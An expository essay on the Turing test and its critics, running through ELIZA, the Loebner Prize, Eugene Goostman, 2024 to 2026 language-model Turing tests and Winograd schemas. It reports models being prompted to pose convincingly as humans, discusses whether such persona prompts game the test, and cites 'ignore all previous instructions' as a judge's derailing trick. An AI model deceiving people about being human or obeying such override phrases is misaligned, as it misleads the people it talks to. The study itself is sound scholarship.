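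### From typed answers to a whole body

One concern about the Chinese room is that nothing connects its symbols to the world. A robot with cameras and arms could connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle replies that he could sit inside the robot too. The cameras' pictures would reach him as more Chinese characters, and the characters he sent back would move the arms, but he would still have no idea what was going on.

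The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts that the Chinese room defeats the typed test but not that it defeats the robot. He argues that sensing and moving involve more than manipulating symbols, so a man who only manipulates symbols isn't doing everything the robot does. In Harnad (1991), *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, he therefore argues for a Total Turing Test:

1. We credit other people with minds because we can't tell them apart from ourselves in what they can do.
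2. People can do far more than exchange typed messages.
3. So a machine should have to match all that people can do, with their bodies as well as in words, before we credit it with a mind on the same grounds.

The extension requires more evidence, but Harnad doesn't claim that it provides certainty. No test of performance can guarantee that a body has a mind.

Block would not accept the Total Turing Test as sufficient, because he thinks his look-up machine could pass that as well. Suppose that Martians have eyes like cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such series is possible in a given period. Programmers could in principle list them all and pair each with a suitable movement. The resulting robot would act intelligently in every situation but be no more intelligent than the typed version. Because the list would be unimaginably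 long, the example again counts against defining intelligence as passing the test, but it hardly weakens the evidence that a real robot would provide by passing.

The psychologist Robert French objects to Harnad on different grounds. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he argues that a harder test is unnecessary because typed questions can already detect differences between bodies, though he doesn't consider this a strength of typed tests.

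### Questions only a person could answer

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that anything that passed would be intelligent, but argues that almost nothing could pass. He illustrates this with a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail, so the philosophers only have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull.

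French's argument that Turing's test has the same fault is:

1. Some questions draw on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime.
2. Only something that had experienced the world as people do would answer these questions as people do.
3. Judges cannot separate such questions from the rest and ban them.
4. Something could be intelligent without having experienced the world as people do.
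5. So Turing's test would fail many intelligent things, and it tests for human intelligence instead of intelligence in general.

French calls these questions "subcognitive". One kind relies on timing. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The day before the test, a judge could measure this effect in volunteers for many pairs of words, and then see which witness has similar times. Another kind asks witnesses to rate invented words. Most people would agree that "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, and that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear but not a glamorous film star, though they might struggle to explain why. French also suggests asking witnesses to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons.

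French thinks banning questions that probe people's associations would be useless, because much ordinary thought depends on the same associations. Seeing an analogy, for example, requires noticing that two apparently unrelated things belong together. Turing's own interrogator asks whether "a winter's day" would do in a sonnet, which is partly a question about how the phrase feels. If judges could ask only for capital cities and the number of sides in a triangle, they would learn little about anyone's intelligence. French adds that a person with eyes on her knees would experience cycling, long trousers and crowded corridors so differently that a good judge could detect it from her typed answers.

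The weakest premise is that only something with a human life could answer as people do. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) tested it with a simple program that counted how often words appeared near each other on some 350 million web pages. To rate the name "Flugly", the program looked for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". On a scale from 1 to 10, the name scored 1 for a Hollywood actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order French had given.

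The demonstration was small. Turney turned each question into a search by hand, although he allowed himself only one try at each. The actress's score came from a single web page, and his scale automatically gave the lowest result a 1 and the highest a 10. *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* replied that the program fails even on simple questions of this type, because it can't take account of context or of how the concepts relate, and that a clever judge would unmask such a program anyway.

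Turney still had a good point. People write about their lives in great detail, so a machine may be able to pick up human associations from text without having lived a human life. Language models learn from far more text than Turney used, with much more sophisticated methods, and some have now passed versions of Turing's test. That makes French's premise look doubtful, but it doesn't quite refute him, because his judge has a day's worth of polling data that ordinary judges don't have.

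French's complaint about the test's purpose still applies even if machines can pass, because a machine that learned to rate cereal names as people do would have become more human, but not obviously more intelligent. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he recommended that people stop trying to make the computer pass for a person, and instead accept it as a sophisticated source of information and talk to it as one.

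### Imitation as a goal

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had gone further in 1995. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, are less concerned with what a pass would prove than with what happens to researchers who try to achieve one. Their case comes to this:

1. A good research goal lets people measure partial progress towards it.
2. The imitation game can detect only complete success.
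3. A good research goal also rewards abilities that are worth having.
4. The imitation game rewards deception and penalises abilities that people lack.
5. So passing the Turing test is not a sensible goal for AI.

The claim that only complete success counts is overstated, because a program that deceives interrogators in 20% of games has got further than one that deceives them in 5%. But Hayes and Ford reply that researchers could make a great deal of progress before the score moved, since a man imitating a woman would lose almost every game if a tenth of what he said sounded unfeminine. Whitby similarly complains in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* that an all-or-nothing test doesn't show what partial success would be.

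Hayes and Ford's point about deception is harder to answer. A winning entry in the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then deleted and corrected it at human speed. They admit this was clever, but say a field that rewards such tricks will produce "an artificial con artist". They say it will also undervalue its most useful machines, which are often useful because they are unlike people. Critics dismissed specialised AI programs as "brittle" because they worked only in their own domain, although engineers don't criticise other machines for being unable to do unrelated jobs.

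Hayes and Ford compare this with the history of flight. For centuries, inventors tried to copy birds, and around 1900 one of them patented a flying suit covered in feathers. That was reasonable while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers and others split the problem into parts, such as lift and stability, and solved each by whatever means worked. Aeroplanes now fly faster than any bird, though they can't land on a branch. The analogy may be a little too neat, because people can see whether something flies but have no equally plain way to see whether it thinks. Turing proposed imitation because people couldn't agree on whether a machine thinks.

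Hayes and Ford's argument also leaves open whether passing would show thinking, because a goal can be a bad one even if reaching it would prove a lot. Memorizing a whole encyclopedia would show that a student had a remarkable memory, but few teachers would assign it.

### What the judge contributes

The same program could deceive half of one group of judges and none of another, so a machine's result can depend on who judges it. Block raises this problem before he removes the judge from his version of the test. Some people have confided in very simple conversation programs, and he thinks it would be silly for a machine's ability to think to depend on how gullible people are.

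Hayes and Ford describe the Turing test as a flawed experiment because it succeeds when the judge finds no difference between the machine and a person. Psychology students learn to avoid such designs, since a more careful study might have found a difference. If a judge can't tell a machine from a person, either the machine is very good or the judge asked the wrong questions, and the result doesn't show which. Judges also get better at spotting machines as they meet more of them, and they sometimes mistake people for machines. At one Loebner competition, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs full of information.

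In 1996 Stuart Watt argued that the test relies on the judge's everyday habit of attributing minds to others based on their behaviour. This habit helps people socially, but it also leads them to see minds where there may be none. He proposed an inverted test, in which the machine does the judging, so that researchers could study how observers attribute minds.

Testers can reduce the result's dependence on the judges by using many judges, choosing experienced ones, and running some games with two humans to measure how often judges err when no machine is present. The result still describes only how a machine did against particular judges at a particular time, so it is incomplete without a description of those judges.

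### Looking inside the machine

French's objection and Hayes and Ford's complaint about deception apply to tests of imitation but have little force against an ordinary benchmark. Like an algebra exam, an ordinary benchmark doesn't require the test-taker to seem human or deduct marks for working too fast. The problem of the judge also mostly disappears, because answers are checked against a key, but it returns wherever people score answers by how much they like them.

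Block's and Searle's arguments apply to any test of behaviour, including an algebra exam. Block's is more of a practical problem for benchmarks than for Turing's test. Shieber could answer it because a judge may ask anything, so a list of every reply would be too large to fit in the universe. But a machine can pass a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions with a list of only 1,000 answers, and its perfect score would then be almost no evidence of whether it can do algebra.

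Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, sees the same weakness when AI companies use high scores to show that their systems are intelligent. He traces the habit to Turing's test and argues that there are hard limits to what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour. He wants researchers to stop chasing scores and study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. In the algebra case, that would mean finding out whether the machine looks up the answer or works it out by a method that would also solve new problems.

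New questions can often separate those two machines without anyone opening them, as they do with students who have memorised past papers. Looking inside is more useful when new questions are hard to write, or when a machine might be using a shortcut that the questions don't expose. But researchers still have to decide which mechanisms count as intelligent, and Block admits that he can't say what "richness" of processing his look-up machine lacks. He also argues that if we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as we do, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours. So an unfamiliar mechanism may prove very little either way, although a table of answers is good evidence against intelligence. Searle thinks that no program is sufficient for understanding, so no program that researchers found would persuade him.

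## Turing tests that were run, from ELIZA to 2026

The programs that judges questioned were far weaker than the machines philosophers argued about. For about fifty years, the most successful programs played characters who had a plausible reason to answer badly.

### ELIZA and PARRY

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that converses like a psychotherapist. It looks for trigger words in what the user types and gives a stock response, or it rephrases the user's sentence with the pronouns swapped. If someone types "I am angry with my brother", a program like this can reply "Why are you angry with your brother?" without storing any information about anger or brothers. The role suits it because therapists can answer almost any remark with a question.

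Weizenbaum ran no contest and set no pass mark for ELIZA. It became a candidate for Turing's test only inadvertently, as Wellyanto and colleagues note, and Weizenbaum objected. The program has since been more useful as a control. An attentive judge ought to recognize it as a machine, so its score roughly indicates how often judges mistake a machine with almost no ability for a human.

PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, simulates a paranoid patient. In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of typed conversations, some with PARRY and some with real patients, and asked them to pick out the program. The psychiatrists did no better than chance, according to Shieber. Shieber thinks this was perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on Turing's test.

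The judges were experts, which should have made the test harder for PARRY to pass, but they read conversations instead of holding them, so they couldn't follow up a suspicious answer. The choice of patient helped PARRY even more, because paranoid people, like bad conversation programs, often ignore a question or reply with something irrelevant. Weizenbaum parodied this by announcing a model of an autistic child that responded to nothing and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

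In what Shieber calls "PARRY's finesse", the builder picks a character whose ordinary behaviour includes the program's faults, so judges attribute those faults to the character.

### The first Loebner contest

On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize, founded by Hugh Loebner. The organisers billed it as the first real Turing test. Daniel Dennett, who had argued that the test is strong only when judges may ask anything, chaired the prize committee. The committee restricted the test because it thought no program of the day had any chance in an unrestricted one.

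The committee found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, and they typed to six programs and two people. They were meant to have about fifteen minutes with each, but equipment trouble and press deadlines cut this to about seven. Every program and person had a single topic, such as burgundy wine or Shakespeare, and judges had to keep to it. They also had to talk as they would to a stranger, without "trickery or guile". Shieber, one of the referees, recalls the officials trying to work out what this meant. A judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket counted as a trick.

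The $1,500 prize went to the program that judges ranked as most human on average, so no program had to reach a pass mark. Each judge also marked the point in the ranking that separated those they thought were human from those they thought were machines. Judges put programs on the human side eight times out of a possible 60, or 13%. Five of those eight went to the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which means half the judges took it for a person. Under the 30% rule, which turns Turing's forecast into a pass mark, a program had therefore already passed in 1991. Weintraub advertised it as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf.

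PC Therapist mostly repeated what judges said to it, often ungrammatically. Discover (1992) reported that Weintraub had entered it under the heading "whimsical conversation". That is a style rather than a topic, so changes of subject and nonsense could pass as whimsy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, he suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade. Shieber thinks Weintraub had found a loophole and thoroughly deserved to win.

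Three judges also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a computer when she answered questions about Shakespeare. At least one did so because they thought no human could know so much about him. Perfect arithmetic would count against a machine in Turing's game for the same reason.

Some of the errors may have come from the set-up. The committee had told judges to expect at least two humans, and the broken equipment left exactly two. A judge who mistook one of these humans for a machine then had to count a program as human to follow the instructions. The contest's director, Robert Epstein, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

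Shieber mainly objected that an annual prize for the best attempt rewards the wrong work when a real solution is far off. He imagines a prize for human-powered flight offered in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and since a year is too short to invent the aerofoil, everyone else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same about AI after watching the contest.

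The organisers later dropped the restriction on topics, but entrants could still pose as a convenient character. One winner in the late 1990s claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. The contest last ran in 2019.

### Eugene Goostman

At a competition held by the University of Reading in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human (*Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication*, 2016). Vladimir Veselov and his team had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, who might plausibly know little and misunderstand questions in a second language. The organisers announced a pass under the 30% rule.

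Reports of the event usually give the number of judges as 30, so 33% would be ten people. A 95% interval for ten out of 30 (by Wilson's method) runs from about 19% to 51%, which is roughly the range of long-run deception rates that fit the result. A program with a long-run rate of 20% will deceive ten or more judges out of 30 about 6% of the time. If judges can't tell program from person and guess, ten or fewer will be wrong about 5% of the time. The result would therefore be about equally surprising for a poor program and a perfect imitator. Even if Goostman's true rate were one in three, the organisers would have needed about 730 judges to bring the lower end of the interval above 30%.

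More judges would not have fixed the pass mark, which is well below the 50% error rate expected when judges can only guess. Suppose that judges correctly identify a program in 40% of games and guess at random in the rest. They will be wrong in 30% of games, which is enough for the program to pass.

### Language models with one witness

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, first tested large language models in two-party games, in which the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports the results of their public online test. The best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA, 20% for the older GPT-3.5 and 66% for real people.

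The follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), randomly assigned 500 paid participants either to act as human witnesses or to question one witness for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, and the researchers counted 50% or more as a pass.

But a score of 50% means much less when the judge questions one witness instead of two. A judge who calls everyone human gives every machine 100%, and a suspicious judge can give a perfect imitator zero. Judges in this experiment called real people human 67% of the time, which is a better baseline than 50%. GPT-4 scored 13 points lower than the real people, so judges could apparently tell the difference to some extent.

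### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

When a judge compares a human and a machine side by side, the judge's general trust or suspicion matters much less, because exactly one witness is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used this design. Jones and Bergen released their first results as a preprint in 2025, then added a longer test and published the paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026.

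The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates from the researchers' own university and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human, and the pass mark was 50%. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

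The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. A language model receives a prompt, a set of written instructions, before the conversation starts. The basic prompt explained the game, supplied recent news, and told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and the two main models after testing five prompts and seven models in an earlier study.

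| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four, well above chance in both groups. This result avoids Hayes and Ford's objection that a pass may only mean the judges missed a difference. LLaMa's pass is less secure because its win rate was above chance with the Prolific participants but not with the undergraduates.

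Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, but a machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time, so the conversations did contain a usable difference, which the interrogators misinterpreted. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can seem more human than most people, just as it might write better poetry than most people. GPT-4.5 easily passes by Turing's criterion, which requires only that interrogators be wrong often enough.

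Without the persona, the result depended on the judges. Neither model scored significantly below 50% with the Prolific participants, but both clearly failed with the undergraduates. The students may have had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about it. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, though they did better than the Prolific participants with almost every kind of question.

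GPT-4o and ELIZA, in the bottom two rows of the table, scored about the same, even though GPT-4o can explain a legal contract or write a computer program and ELIZA mostly rearranges the user's words. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was nothing like the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

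Jones and Bergen categorized the interrogators' questions and the reasons for their verdicts. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's examples include a sum and a chess problem. The reasons they gave most often concerned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation flowed. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did this, and they may have been better judges anyway. Weintraub's advice about gibberish seems to have held up well. Asking about the weather or human experiences helped least, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both.

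Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness human for not knowing something any AI should know. Similar reasoning had misled judges in 1991, when they took Cynthia Clay for a program because she knew so much about Shakespeare. No program of that time knew much about Shakespeare, so the clue wasn't yet reliable.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games and LLaMa won 56% of 151, while ELIZA won 17%. Both language models passed again. LLaMa's win rate was down from 65% against Prolific participants in the shorter games, and ELIZA's also fell. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, though LLaMa's drop is small enough to be chance.

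### A test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They followed the 1950 paper as closely as they could, with a human and a machine side by side and no time limit. They also ran the game between a man and a woman, which almost everyone else leaves out, although Turing's criterion depends on it. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and the players came from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand.

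Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. In the other 37 games, they identified the man 16 times, or 43%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed the test, since it deceived interrogators 3% of the time and men deceived them 57% of the time.

Temtsin and colleagues think that earlier tests stopped too soon. Their computer games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 games of either kind ended within five minutes. But they found no link between the length of a game and whether the verdict was right. That is weak evidence about time limits, because interrogators could stop when they felt sure and might have done worse if someone had cut them off. Jones and Bergen's longer games are better evidence. The models passed in those games when interrogators had about as much time as Temtsin's took on average.

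The model and its instructions probably explain more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen cite another three-party test of an older model in which judges also caught the machine more than 90% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo played a student at the university, but its prompt called for formal answers of up to two sentences with frequent grammatical mistakes, a style few students use in chat.

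The game between men and women also gives a rough idea of how Jones and Bergen's models would do by Turing's own criterion. If men deceive interrogators 57% of the time, GPT-4.5 passes with 73%, GPT-5 narrowly passes with 59%, and LLaMa narrowly fails with 56%. But the men's rate comes from only 37 games, and its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 71%. Only GPT-4.5 scores above that range. Even that comparison mixes students in New Zealand with Americans and paid online participants, who may be easier or harder to fool.

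### The Finnish test

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a language model to fail a Turing test in Finland. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis raised there had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen registered their prediction before testing ChatGPT 5.2 on 36 judges in May 2026 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026).

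Each judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and said which was the person's. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions on average. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had said the model would pass if the judges' results did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed.

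This rule makes passing easier when there are fewer judges, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Of the 33 judges who decided, 52% were right, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 67%. That result is just about consistent with judges who can identify the model two times in three. The experiment also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could identify any machine at all. The verdicts after each question, 66 right and 70 wrong, support the pass somewhat better, but they are not independent because each judge gave several.

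The judges' reasons make the result more convincing. In 23 cases they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. They assumed a machine would write textbook Finnish, but the model was often the one writing casually. In Segersven's earlier work, where the impostors were people, language was the best clue.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can convince judges with particular beliefs about AI that it belongs to a particular group. A model that passes among Finns may fail elsewhere. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model's answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear.

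### Does the persona prompt game the test?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without changing the model. Critics can say that the persona, like PARRY's, excuses weak answers, since a shy young person may give short answers, miss the point or not know things. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that Goostman strongly resembled the character GPT-4 had played in the 2024 test, a young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes. They suspect that GPT-4 passed because of this character. Nobody told the human witnesses which sort of person seems most human, and Jones and Bergen admit that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

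On the other reading, the prompt tells the machine to do what Turing asked for. The man in his game lies about his hair, the machine is supposed to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in 1952 Turing allowed it "all sorts of tricks". Jones and Bergen add that every machine needs some instructions. Without any, a language model would fail at once by stating that it was an AI. A company could also train the same behaviour into a model, and the objection to the prompt would then no longer apply.

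Their other defence is that tricks alone can't win a three-party test, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying. This is less convincing, because if a judge goes by style, a stylistic trick may be enough to beat a real person who happens to write in full sentences. Something like that seems to have happened in Finland. But a persona isn't enough on its own either. Goostman had an excellent one and reached only 33%, and ELIZA's gave it an ideal reason to keep asking questions, yet it still lost about four games in five.

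A language model that converses fluently may still need to be given a human persona to pass a Turing test. The persona doesn't make the model more intelligent, but without one, judges may recognize it as a machine. Adopting a persona is a legitimate part of a test of whether a model can pass as human, but if the test is meant to measure intelligence, a higher pass rate from a better persona shouldn't count as evidence of greater intelligence.

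Whether the persona prompt counts as gaming likewise depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the ability to pass for a person in a short chat, the prompt is not gaming, because it makes the model better at that. GPT-4.5 did the task Turing set. If the test is meant to measure intelligence, the prompt is gaming by the definition used here, even if nobody meant to cheat, because it raised the score by 37 points without making the model more intelligent. The lower score without the prompt isn't a fair measure of intelligence either, because companies train their models to be helpful, well-informed assistants, and judges can recognise one.

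Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish study suggests that models have become better at working this out. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt, rather than writing a character themselves. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who uses incomplete sentences, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and doesn't try to seem intelligent. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue that judges might have used.

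Wellyanto and colleagues have proposed a Personal Imitation Game, which keeps builders from choosing a convenient character by requiring the impostor to pass for a particular person whom the judge knows. They built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's private messages, and had friends and colleagues judge it against the real person. The game sets a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges can't simply ask what they gave the researcher for a birthday. The judges picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to show whether they could tell the two apart.

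## Chess, Winograd schemas and the charge of moving the goalposts

Researchers can avoid arguments about personas and gullible judges by giving a machine a task with a clear right answer, such as winning a game of chess. The task then has to stand in for intelligence, and the reasoning usually runs like this:

1. People need general intelligence to do the task.
2. So anything that does the task has general intelligence.
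3. This machine does the task.
4. So this machine has general intelligence.

The first step is about people, but the second is an empirical claim that no narrow method will work. A person needs years of lessons to play a Chopin waltz, but a player piano can play it without practice from a roll of punched paper. The second step may be a reasonable guess while nobody has seen a narrow method, but a single narrow machine that does the task refutes it.

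### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, so it might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes this passage and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. But it had the merit of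 turning the inference from chess skill to general intelligence into a prediction that could fail, and it failed in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games.

Deep Blue used a design that dates from the 1950s. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that a search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. Suppose the machine is choosing between two moves, and its opponent has two replies to each. After the first move, the replies lead to positions worth +1 and +2 to the machine, and after the second, −1 and +6. The machine scores each move by the reply that would leave it worst off, so the first move is worth +1 and the second −1, and it plays the first. Once it has found the −1, it can skip the +6, because the second move is already worse than the first. Programmers call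 this shortcut alpha-beta search.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the number of lines grows about 35-fold with each half-move (a move by one side). Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two a second. In three minutes, Kasparov could examine about 360 positions and Deep Blue 36 billion, enough for the machine to follow every line for nearly seven half-moves. At its best, alpha-beta search examines only about the square root of the full number of positions, which would double that depth to nearly fourteen.

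Deep Blue also contained a good deal of human chess knowledge. Slides about its chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe a plan to include every evaluation term found in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. The machine had 480 of these chips.

Davis wrote his review after the 1996 match, in which Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue. He pointed out that the program couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, similarly said that chess programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). Hofstadter's reaction, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, was "Deep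 Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He thought people had learned nothing from the machine about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

Anyone who had shared Hofstadter's view in 1979 had to either conclude in 1997 that Deep Blue had general intelligence or drop the second step. Both choices were logically consistent, but dropping the step was reasonable because there was independent evidence, such as Davis's bishop question, that Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess.

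AI researchers then turned to the game of Go, which Plaat calls "the new grand test of intelligence". Go offers many more moves per turn than chess, so Deep Blue's kind of search works poorly. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo relied on neural networks and on sampling possible moves instead of trying them all. More of it was learned than in Deep Blue, but it too played only one board game.

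### Winograd schemas

Most people play chess badly and are no less intelligent for it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, make this point to explain why a later test used working out what a pronoun refers to, which nearly everyone does without effort.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema test in 2010 as a replacement for Turing's. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could be either the councilmen or the demonstrators. Readers choose the councilmen without noticing the ambiguity, because councilmen who fear violence have a reason to refuse a permit, whereas the demonstrators' own fear would rarely give them one. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" becomes the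 demonstrators, since a council might well refuse a permit to people who call for violence.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two, which changes the noun a pronoun refers to. A system sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks between two candidate nouns. This design defeats many tricks. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that doesn't involve the changed word.

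Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away by itself. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" is also excluded, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. He expected the remaining pairs to require common sense, and the test to be trivial to score and hard to game.

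The Winograd Schema Challenge was hard to pass for several years. Its only contest, held in 2016, began with a qualifying round of 60 ambiguous pronouns, taken mostly from published writing. The best of six systems scored 58%, so none reached the second round or won the $25,000 prize. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the examples published beforehand, and did no better than chance on new ones.

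Language models then raised scores sharply within about a year. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score above chance on the original collection was 57.1%, in 2018. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. People score about 95%. The new systems had trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and the best of them had then trained on a large collection of similar sentences written by paid online workers.

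Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, wrote its post-mortem with Kocijan. They conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They trace the mistake to the assumption that a computer must do a task by the same method people use. The second step of the argument for chess is the same assumption, applied to general intelligence instead of common sense.

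The sentences also had flaws. Simple word associations give the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences that researchers used most often. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But this flaw can't explain the scores of 2019. A program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. A program that scored 90% must have got at least 88% of the other sentences right.

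Memorised answers can't fully explain the systems' scores either, because in June 2019 one system scored 89% on a version of the test whose sentences came from an unpublished collection. The systems had become good at working out what pronouns refer to, which is a real ability but much narrower than common sense.

### The AI effect

Many AI researchers complain that whatever machines master stops counting as intelligence, a pattern they call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI systems humanlike or better. Béchard adds that chess stopped being seen as a sign of thinking soon after Deep Blue won, and that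 GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test got little news coverage.

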